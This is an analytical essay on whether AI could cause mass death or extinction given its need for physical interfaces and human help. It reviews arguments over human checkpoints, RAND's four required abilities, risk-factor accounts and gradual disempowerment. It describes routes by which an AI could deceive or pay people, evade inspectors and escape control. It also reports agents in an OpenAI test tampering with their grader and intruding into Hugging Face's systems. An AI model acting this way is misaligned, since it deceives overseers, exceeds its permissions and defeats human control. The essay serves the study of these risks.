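# Whether AI's Dependence on Physical Means Limits the Destruction It Could Cause

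## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program that produces text, images, sound and commands to other software. None of these can injure anybody directly. Many people who build such systems nevertheless believe that AI could one day kill much or all of humanity. Anyone who believes this needs to explain what physical steps would lead from a program's output to a person's death, and who or what would carry them out.

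The belief reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, announced a one-sentence statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among them. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, but professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology did. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people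 found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, and that they hoped to "open up discussion".

They got their discussion, partly because the sentence leaves out how AI would cause harm. It lists AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but AI may not be the same sort of danger. A virus kills by infecting people and a warhead by blast, heat and fallout, while AI has no comparable way of killing. If AI could cause deaths on that scale only by starting a pandemic or a nuclear war, then it is a new cause of two old dangers, and the obstacles to those dangers also limit the destruction AI could cause.

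### Physical interfaces

A physical interface is anything that turns a program's output into a change in the physical world. The most familiar examples are equipment that computers already run. A heating app sends a temperature setting to a thermostat, which turns on a boiler. Engineers call such equipment cyber-physical systems, a term that also covers power grids, factories and drones.

Robots are machines of this sort too, but they deserve separate treatment because they can handle objects that aren't connected to a computer. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) gives a first-hand account of a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse taking boxes off a shelf and putting them into a chute for delivery workers.

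A program can also order physical objects from companies that make them. Online print shops turn an uploaded file into a poster and mail it to the customer, and commercial laboratories similarly make and ship DNA from a submitted sequence. The program needs an account and a means of payment, but no machinery of its own.

That leaves human intermediaries, people who carry out a physical step for an AI, knowingly or not. A driver who turns left because a navigation app displays an arrow is one example. An AI might obtain such help by persuasion, which means any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the person's reasoning, and it includes deception. A navigation app persuades drivers when it recommends a quicker road, and it would be manipulating them if it invented a roadblock to send them past a sponsor's petrol station. An AI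 might also pay people to help, which may require no false statement, since people often do a job without asking what it is for.

Most real sequences of events involve several interfaces. A laboratory order, for example, passes through a web form, a machine, a technician and a courier. A checkpoint is a step on the way to catastrophe that people must carry out or allow, and could refuse. The technician's step is a checkpoint because the technician could decline to fill the order. How much safety a checkpoint provides depends on whether the person there can tell that something is wrong. A courier could refuse to carry a sealed parcel, but has no reason to without knowing what is inside.

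### Channels and outcomes

A channel is a known route to mass death or collapse, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or extreme climate change. AI could start events along a channel, or it could be a risk factor, meaning that it makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to it without directly causing it. For example, forged videos could convince two governments in a crisis that each is about to attack the other. If war followed, it might not have happened without the videos, even though the governments launched the missiles.

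The terms for the outcome a channel leads to cause more confusion. In September 2026 researchers at Anthropic publicly acknowledged some chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster. Elon Musk had put it at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. But some people use "doom" to mean extinction, others the collapse of civilisation, and others humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both answer "20%" may expect different futures, and evidence against one may have no bearing on the other.

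Extinction is the death of every human being. A global catastrophe does grave harm to people across the world but leaves humanity able to recover. The threshold for a global catastrophe is a matter of convention. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of deaths amounting to a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, which is above the lower threshold but well below the higher one.

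A nuclear war could kill most of humanity without causing extinction. One modelling team whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, through famine after smoke dimmed the sun. Another team expects less smoke and a milder result. Even on the first team's estimate, about three billion people would survive, roughly as many as were alive in the early 1960s. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

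Existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, lies between these two. The usual definition comes from Bostrom (2013). *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* treats extinction as only one of four kinds of existential catastrophe. In the other three, humanity stagnates for good, for example after a collapse from which it never rebuilds; reaches technological maturity in a form with a flaw that nobody can repair; or reaches it in good shape and ruins its prospects afterwards. The paper also quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could have a billion years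 of habitable Earth ahead of them. Whether or not one accepts that moral ranking, killing the last 1% of humanity is a separate task from killing the rest, and perhaps a much harder one.

Bostrom's definition concerns the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which might include an AI that outlived its makers. If so, an AI could kill every human without causing extinction in this sense. For a question about whether AI could kill people, it is safer to use extinction in its plain sense, the death of all humans.

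Loss of control is a different kind of outcome because it is defined by who holds power, whatever the death toll. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, applies the term to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. An untraceable program that had copied itself onto a few hundred rented computers might meet that definition while threatening no one. A narrower sense, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that hold decisive power, matters more for catastrophe.

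The following cases show how the four terms come apart.

| Case | Global catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | Extinction | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A war kills half of humanity and the survivors rebuild | Yes | No | No | No |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers, though some people live on | No, because there is no recovery | Yes | No | No |
| A small group uses an obedient AI to design a disease that kills everyone | No, because there is no recovery | Yes | Yes | No |
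| AI systems run armies and banks, nobody can switch them off, and nobody has died | Not yet | Only if it is permanent and ruins humanity's prospects | No | Yes |

### Motive, ability and route

People who argue about AI catastrophe often fail to separate whether an AI would want to cause harm, whether it could, and how it would do so. Bengio and colleagues make a similar division for loss of control, asking whether AI systems will have the necessary capabilities, whether they will have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and whether people will deploy the systems where they have the opportunity to do so. "Propensity" is a more careful word than "want" because it describes how a system tends to behave and leaves open whether it wants anything.

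An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A program with a strong tendency towards harm and no connection to anything outside its own computer has no route. A harmless program with excellent routes becomes dangerous as soon as a malicious person gives it instructions, so the motive need not come from the AI at all. This is why the physical argument can leave motive aside. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, did so when they studied whether AI could cause extinction and not whether it would try, as their lead author Michael Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

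Ability and route are harder to separate, because a skill is useful only where there is something to use it on. Even great skill at breaking into computers is little use against a valve that opens only by hand. Bengio and colleagues name three relevant features of a deployment: access, permissions and criticality. For an AI that helps to run a dam, access is the set of channels through which it can affect anything, such as a connection to the control network. Its permissions are the actions that the operators have authorised, which might include opening the sluices or might be limited to sending alerts. Criticality is the importance of the system, which is high for a dam above a city. People choose all three, though commercial pressure often pushes them to grant more.

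Ability also depends on which AI is under discussion. Near-term AI means systems that exist now or that we can expect within a few years, without assuming intelligence far beyond the human level. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. An obstacle that would stop near-term AI might not stop a superintelligence, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from people having different systems in mind.

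### Two positions

Sceptics argue that an AI, however clever, has to work within the laws of nature. They see no good reason to expect it to find new physics, meaning laws or effects not yet known, that would give it a new way to kill. It would therefore have to use the channels that already exist. People control the physical steps on each of those channels, so they would have many checkpoints at which they could notice the danger and refuse. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a version of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in reply to the 2023 statement.

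Their opponents can accept the physics, since known laws permit hydrogen bombs, lethal viruses and a great deal of new technology, such as a virus that no one has yet designed. They deny that the need for human hands on the physical steps provides much protection, because an AI that can persuade, deceive or pay people could get those steps done. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) makes this argument and adds that an AI could gain control of a society by killing far fewer people than extinction requires. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how reliably people would refuse to help, which is an empirical question.

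### AI in late 2026

AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can now complete long pieces of work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In May, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, though METR warned that measurements at that length are noisy. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on evidence published before December 2025, had judged sustained autonomous work not yet feasible and had taken some reassurance from that, but their judgement soon became outdated. By November, METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), had found that the abilities relevant to AI research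 were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The same agents do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

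Physical work is much further behind. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* points out that nearly all visible progress in AI is in work that can be done inside a computer, while progress in physical work consists mostly of test sites and demonstration videos. In late 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence had a robot attempt household tasks such as turning a sock inside out. The robot succeeded 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. A warehouse robot that Understanding AI described needed about 40 seconds per box, and its makers had to retrain it for every new product.

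The gap may narrow fast. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes how OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for physical tasks, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when given a robotic arm. The average price of a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. But more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, and people still do most of the world's lifting, wiring, mixing and repair.

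## The argument that AI lacks the physical means

In their July 2023 *Noema* essay, Richards and colleagues set out the sceptical case in enough detail for a reader to test each step. They grant, for the sake of argument, that somebody builds a superintelligence, so any reassurance has to come from the physical world and not from a weakness in the AI.

They were answering an argument by analogy: humans have wiped out less intelligent species, so a more intelligent AI might wipe out humans. They reply that intelligence does not usually decide such matters. In the Late Devonian period the spread of plants changed the atmosphere, and scientists think this helped to cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably cleverer than a plant. What counts, on this view, is the physical means by which one species ends another. Their reasoning comes to this:

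1. When one species has ended another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming, or by altering the climate or habitat.
2. AI on its own can do none of these. People supply its resources, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build and how to power them.
3. AI depends on people for power, chips and upkeep, and a superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity.
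4. AI could do without people only if machines ran the whole chain of production, from mines to chip factories to internet cables. The way there is long, and people could intervene at each major step.
5. Extinction by a rogue AI, meaning one that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, is therefore very unlikely, and people would see the danger coming.

Richards and colleagues do not rule out such an extinction. They accept that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for example if a government built it into an automatic nuclear strike system and the AI behaved unexpectedly. They think a flawed and fairly stupid system is more likely to cause such a disaster than a brilliant one.

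### Whether past extinctions limit future ones

The list of causes leaves out disease. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) describes a skin fungus of frogs and other amphibians that has caused more than 70 extinctions and endangered about 500 other species. The fungus came from the Korean peninsula, and people carried it around the world in the amphibian trade. On Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, two native species of rat disappeared within about a decade of the arrival of black rats in 1899. Among museum specimens of the native rats, only those collected after the black rats arrived contain traces of a parasite common in black rats.

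Recorded extinctions are rarely attributed to disease. One study that McCallum and colleagues cite attributed only 31 of 833 extinctions to it, though they suspect an undercount. Such extinctions can also be expected to be rare because an infection that passes from one animal to the next spreads more slowly as its hosts become scarce, and it often dies out before they do. The amphibian fungus escapes this limit because more tolerant species keep it in circulation. This matters to the argument about AI because a pathogen needs no intelligence or strength, and people spread this one without meaning to.

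A new disease falls under the third cause on the list only if any change to the frogs' environment counts. On so broad a reading, a nuclear winter and an engineered pandemic count too, and the list no longer excludes anything that people worry about. Even on a narrow reading, the third cause covers a scenario ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions, in which an AI indifferent to human survival modifies the Earth's environment on a large scale. The Devonian plants are an awkward example for the sceptics here, since they did their damage as a side effect of growing.

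Even a complete list would cover only what organisms have done so far. A list of causes of death in war drawn up in 1944 would not have included nuclear weapons, although the laws of physics already permitted them. People have repeatedly added to such lists by building things. Past extinctions are some evidence of which kinds of process can end a species, but they cannot establish what a new technology will do.

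### What "on its own" leaves out

The claim that AI cannot compete, hunt or alter the climate on its own is close to true today. But people rarely act alone on a large scale either. A general can destroy a city by ordering a bombardment, without firing a gun. AI's inability to act alone therefore rules out destruction only if people will not do the parts it cannot. They might do them because an AI deceived or paid them, or for their own reasons, as a government might when it wants an autonomous weapon.

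Richards and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligence might be able to manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They propose treating this like phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into revealing passwords. Organisations train their staff to recognise phishing and install software to filter it, and society could likewise invest in "AI literacy" and in tools against manipulation by AI. They add that speculation about a superintelligence's tactics might be interesting but offers no concrete defence.

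This is sensible policy, but it concedes much of the argument. The original claim was about what AI physically cannot do. If people could carry out physical tasks for it, the conclusion depends on how well they resist. Phishing is not an encouraging precedent, since criminals still use it after decades of training and filters. The defence also addresses today's scams, whereas Richards and colleagues had agreed to assume a superintelligence. And learning to spot deception does nothing about people who help without being deceived, such as a contractor willing to do an odd job for money.

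Suppose an AI's plan needs five people, recruited one after another, and each person it approaches has a 10% chance of agreeing. If the AI can ask only one person for each step, the plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If it can send thousands of messages and refusals have no consequences, it will eventually fill all five places. Now suppose that 5% of those who refuse also alert somebody who can end the plan. The chance of filling one place before an alert is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%, and the chance of filling all five is about 16%. If half of those who refuse raise the alarm, the chance of filling all five falls to about 1 in 5,000. These figures are invented, and real people would not behave independently of one another. Still, when the AI can make unlimited attempts, most of the safety comes from people who report the request, and they will do so only if they realise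 that something is wrong.

### Whether dependence protects people

Richards and colleagues give two reasons why an AI that depended on people would not destroy them. The first is that people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people, and a superintelligence would know this. The second is that natural selection often produces mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species.

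A prudent AI would have a reason to keep enough people working to supply it for as long as it needed them, but not to keep eight billion people alive or leave them in charge. People need plants, yet they have cut down many forests. *A response to the Richards et al.'s "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk"*, by an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, points out that people whom an AI kept around only as a resource would already have lost control of the future. Prudence also would not restrain a system that was following a malicious person's instructions and had no concern for its own survival.

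*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) traces the evolutionary reason to the writer Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. The paper tests this idea in a mathematical model where AI systems belong to lineages, families of copies that share software and hardware. Some copies spend part of their resources on helping people, while others spend everything on making more copies. Helping slows a lineage's growth, and if the benefits go to humanity as a whole, unhelpful lineages gain from them too. Dependence alone therefore does not favour helpfulness. Helpfulness can spread if failures sometimes strike a whole lineage at once and people restore the helpful systems first. This advantage disappears if people cannot tell which systems are helpful, or if AI becomes able to restore itself.

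In Lo and Zhao's model, AI that cannot restore itself at all never drives the human population to zero, which supports the sceptics. As the number of people falls, they repair less, so each failure cuts the AI population more deeply and AI does less harm to people. People may still suffer a long decline. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The harm in their model also grows with the number of AI systems, so the model does not cover a single act such as the release of a pathogen. Within the model, the protection lasts only while AI remains completely dependent, so it matters a great deal whether people would stop AI from becoming independent.

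### Whether people use checkpoints

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, formalize the argument from checkpoints. They found it in the *Noema* essay and elsewhere, including a book by the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one". Their checkpoints are the decision to build a superintelligence, the handover of the resources it needs, the full automation of the economy, access to weapons of mass destruction, and the off switch. The argument concludes that people are able to prevent a catastrophe because they can intervene at each checkpoint. Richards and colleagues call extinction very unlikely, which also requires that people be likely to use that ability.

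Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence existed. They argue that it could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone cut the power. Their argument is rather hasty, because they infer these abilities from the definition of superintelligence. Being far better than people at every intellectual task does not by itself give an AI access to a system that has no network connection. They have more evidence about the period before superintelligence, when people would have to recognise that a system was dangerous and persuade their rivals to hold back as well. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation where Uuk works, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months, but none of the leading laboratories did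 so.

Anthropic has since given up a checkpoint it had set for itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with one that dropped the pledge to pause, describing the new version as an attempt to reinforce what had worked and to be more open about its decisions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive reasoned that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

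Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect the same pressure throughout the economy. People influence the economy today largely because it needs them. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. As AI takes over more of the work, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that do not. The winners can then use their wealth to influence the laws and public attitudes that might have restrained them. Each step is profitable for whoever takes it, no AI needs to go rogue, and no one ever faces an obvious emergency. The argument is theoretical, and *Gradual Disempowerment* offers no example of a society that has gone through the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

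Still, people do sometimes use a checkpoint against a powerful and profitable industry. Richards and colleagues remarked that data centres do not build themselves, and in 2026 many Americans acted to pause their construction. In July New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, those using 50 megawatts or more, for one year (Reuters, 2026, *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium*). By August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In December a bill with strict rules was on its way to New York's governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*). But New York acted over electricity bills, water and the burden on local communities, not over any danger from AI itself. Maine's governor had vetoed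 a similar freeze in April, and one data centre operator told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment elsewhere.

A checkpoint is also of little help if its inspectors can be fooled. Lo and Zhao's model includes a case in which people cut the growth of AI systems that they judge unhelpful, and misjudge one in ten. Being helpful reduces a system's growth by 10%, while a convincing pretence reduces it by 15% and always succeeds. If the penalty is a 30% cut, helpful systems grow fastest, at 87% of the maximum rate, compared with 85% for pretenders and 73% for openly unhelpful systems. Raising the penalty to a 90% cut makes matters worse, because the inspectors' mistakes then reduce helpful systems' growth to 82%, below that of the pretenders.

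Lo and Zhao also recount a real case from 2026, in which OpenAI ran a test with roughly 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The remaining claim is that people would see the danger coming. Richards and colleagues are right that full automation would be visible, since nobody could automate the world's mines, ports and chip factories in secret. But it may come too late to serve as a warning. An AI would need full automation to survive without people, but it could take part in a catastrophe well before then with human help, especially if the people directing it did not care what happened afterwards.

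### AI as a risk factor

A second version of the claim that AI works only through known dangers is much less reassuring. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) propose that AI matters because it makes those dangers worse, which makes it what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a risk factor. Their standard example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not itself threaten humanity's survival but would push the countries involved to develop, and perhaps use, more terrible weapons. The AI systems they had in mind were already in use in 2022, including facial recognition and the software that chooses what people see on social media.

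Part of their account concerns power. Competition over AI between states could turn into an arms race, which would make cooperation harder and encourage governments to neglect safety. AI may also favour attackers over defenders in computer security, which would add to mistrust between states. They worry too about companies that are too powerful for states to regulate. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of $183 billion in one year, more than the GDP of most countries. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine and Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site. Within states, cheap surveillance of citizens could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. If a regime of that kind ruled the whole world permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, even if everybody survived.

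The other part concerns the quality of information. Social media companies earn money from attention, so their software learns to promote whatever holds it, which is often content that makes people angry. People see more of what they already agree with, become more polarised, and are easier targets for organised deception. Convincing fake videos do further damage because politicians can dismiss real recordings as fake.

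Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen then describe how these changes could add to particular risks. Rivalry between two nuclear states could make a first strike more likely, especially if one gained better access to the other's secrets. Rivalry might also lead a state to develop biological weapons, and the international convention against them had an annual budget of only $1.4 million. In a pandemic, measures such as quarantine and vaccination work only if people trust the authorities enough to follow them, and false information about COVID-19 had already shown how that trust can fail. Limiting climate change also requires the public and politicians to agree on the danger and on what to do about it. Polarisation makes it harder to pass laws against any of these threats. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe some more direct ways AI could add to the risks, including its energy use and the help it might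 give someone designing a pathogen.

Their list of dangers includes a rogue AI, since an arms race could lead developers to cut corners on safety while building a far more capable system. But AI could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics and climate change without going rogue. Software that promotes angry posts, for example, is doing what its owners built it to do. AI would not need a body either, because people launch the missiles, refuse the vaccines and burn the coal. They would do these things without AI, but AI changes how often they do them by changing what they believe, whom they fear and how much power they have.

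The weakness of the account is that nobody knows how large these effects are. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw a diagram of the causal paths and note that tension between states feeds five of the six dangers they consider, while surveillance feeds only one. They admit that counting arrows is a speculative way to compare risks, and they offer no probabilities. To see what is missing, suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, and that AI raises it by a quarter, to 1.25%. Over ten years the chance of war goes from 9.6% to 11.8%. That would be a very serious effect, but the "quarter" is made up, and the true figure could be close to zero. It could even be negative, since AI might also help people to verify treaties or develop vaccines. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave most such benefits aside, so they cannot say whether AI increases risk on balance. (Bucknall did the work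 as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers.)

Both accounts focus on nuclear war, disease and climate, and neither relies on new physics. They disagree about human involvement. Richards and colleagues treat it as a safeguard because people can refuse, whereas Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat it as the weak point because AI affects those people's judgement. Someone could accept both accounts by holding that a rogue AI is unlikely to exterminate humanity and that ordinary AI makes nuclear war more likely. But if the risk-factor account is even partly right, nobody can assume that the checkpoints will stay equally effective, because a government that is misinformed or afraid of falling behind a rival is less likely to stop at one.

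### Whether nearer harms should come first

Richards and colleagues concluded from their argument that extinction by AI should not be a global priority. Governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems, so attention to a remote danger leaves less for surveillance, biased software and lost jobs. They compared the case for worrying about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for not believing is infinite. If a harm can count as infinite, any danger to humanity outweighs everything else, however improbable.

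In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) replied to a similar argument in the journal *Nature*. Price's principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before one can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk one should accept from a technology that might kill everybody. The principle does not depend on treating extinction as an infinite loss. If the probability of extinction were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be eight million lives, and many experts give much higher probabilities. The principle can show that a danger deserves serious attention, but not how much to spend on it, and it depends on probabilities about which experts disagree enormously.

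The two concerns compete more over some policies than others. Richards and colleagues themselves say everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. They see more conflict over rules against publishing AI models openly, which might prevent a dangerous system from spreading but could also make companies less transparent and protect monopolies.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from nearer harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity led people to rate AI as more capable of causing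 a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, participants who read them rated the impact of present harms lower, by 0.42 points out of 10, but this effect did not reappear in the next, larger experiment. Every group remained more worried about present harms than about extinction.

These experiments tested what individuals think after reading a few headlines, but the original complaint was mostly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on funding, regulation and political agendas remain an open question. Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence on politics. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite of what the distraction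 theory predicts. However, this evidence covers only one governor in one year, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist.

Another argument for putting nearer harms first is about timing. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, accepts that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be extremely dangerous. But it recommends that policymakers spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, on the grounds that such a system seems remote and there is "still plenty of time". It cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, and asserts that there is "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents are close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician.

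That last claim is out of date, since METR's November 2026 assessment found that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly. General intelligence may still be further away than AI companies expect, and physical automation lags behind. But the advice to wait depended on an estimate of how much time there was, and within about a year that estimate was wrong about one of its main indicators. Anyone who gives the same advice now is relying on the checkpoints to give warning early enough to act on.

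## What causing extinction would require, and whether extinction is the right test

In May 2025 three RAND researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They turned the physical argument into the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One good counterexample could refute it. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

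They looked for a counterexample in three dangers that people commonly regard as threats to humanity's existence: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Leaving motive aside, they analysed how an AI might exploit each one and whether the attempt could succeed. Only extinction counted as success. Killing 99.99% of people would not have met this standard, because more than 800,000 would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

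The findings did not fully support the hypothesis. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons but could not rule it out for pathogens. They called deliberate heating of the planet a potential counterexample to the hypothesis, though they could not tell what part AI would play in it. Vermeer concluded that extinction by AI would be immensely challenging but not impossible.

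A convincing scenario on any channel would refute the hypothesis, but finding none on the three channels studied would not confirm it, since there might be a fourth. The word "conclusively" also favours the sceptics, because a scenario can be a serious danger even if nobody can show that it would work. Studying the channels one at a time leaves out combinations, as RAND's report acknowledges. A pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centres, and a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to a natural disaster.

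### The four abilities

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all of the following to exterminate humanity, and would fail if it lacked any one:

- an objective to cause extinction;
- control of key cyber-physical systems, such as the means to launch missiles or the plants that make chemicals;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, while avoiding detection for long enough to succeed;
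- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The team put the objective on the list because they thought none of their scenarios could happen by accident. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which nearly everyone dies although nobody set out to kill humanity. Robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and become the majority of consumers and voters. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines then become more profitable than farming, so food runs short. People protest but have little economic or political power left, and most starve.

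The story is an illustration, not a forecast. It requires governments to give robots the vote, and people to leave farmland unprotected while they can still protect it. It also ends with the deaths of "all or almost all" humans, which is a looser standard than RAND's. Still, by RAND's own wording, its finding that intent is necessary applies only to "the three scenarios examined in this study", so the team did not show that every route to extinction requires intent.

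To cause extinction, an AI would have to be able to run without human maintainers, because its first attack would not kill everyone. Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them after the power stations had lost their staff. It would need to keep running only until the last survivors were dead. Even so, of the abilities it would need, this may be the furthest from what AI has now.

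All four abilities describe an AI acting for itself. A group of people who wanted extinction could supply the objective and much of the labour, and would need AI only for the skills they lacked. In RAND's pathogen scenario, people rather than an autonomous AI oversaw and carried out the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). In October 2026 an expert commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* judged that nuclear war and the malicious use of AI both had "extinction potential" this century, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. An editorial published with the analysis described the likelihood of both as low. An AI's failure to meet RAND's four conditions would provide little reassurance about that kind of misuse.

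### The chance of having all four

Requiring four abilities instead of one lowers the risk of extinction less if the abilities tend to arrive together. Suppose each has a 30% chance of existing by some date. If the four are independent, the chance of having them all is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. But if a single advance in AI would bring all four, and none would exist without it, the chance of having them all is 30%.

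In an intermediate case, there might be a 25% chance of an advance that makes each ability 90% likely, and without it each would be only 10% likely. Each ability still has a 30% chance overall, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. If the abilities are otherwise independent, the chance of all four is about 16%, roughly twenty times the figure in the first case.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how closely the real abilities are linked. An AI could plausibly get better at persuading people, hiding from them and breaking into control systems as its general ability improves. Running without maintainers depends on robotics, which lags behind. An objective to kill everyone isn't a skill, and greater ability need not bring it. If a single advance had a 30% chance of happening and would bring the other three abilities, and the objective had an independent 30% chance, the joint probability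 would be 9%. Any such figure is also an upper limit on the chance that a rogue AI causes extinction by these routes, because an AI with all four abilities could still fail.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to multiply factors such as capability, autonomy and access into a single risk score, because how much each factor matters depends on how the harm comes about. For example, a weak system might be enough for a malicious user, and a single action might do great harm without long planning. They agree with RAND that extinction needs its own argument. Anyone who predicts it has to explain why people could not intervene, survive somewhere or adapt. Evidence that AI could wreck the world economy, or even end civilisation, would not provide that explanation.

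### Whether an AI would have to kill everyone

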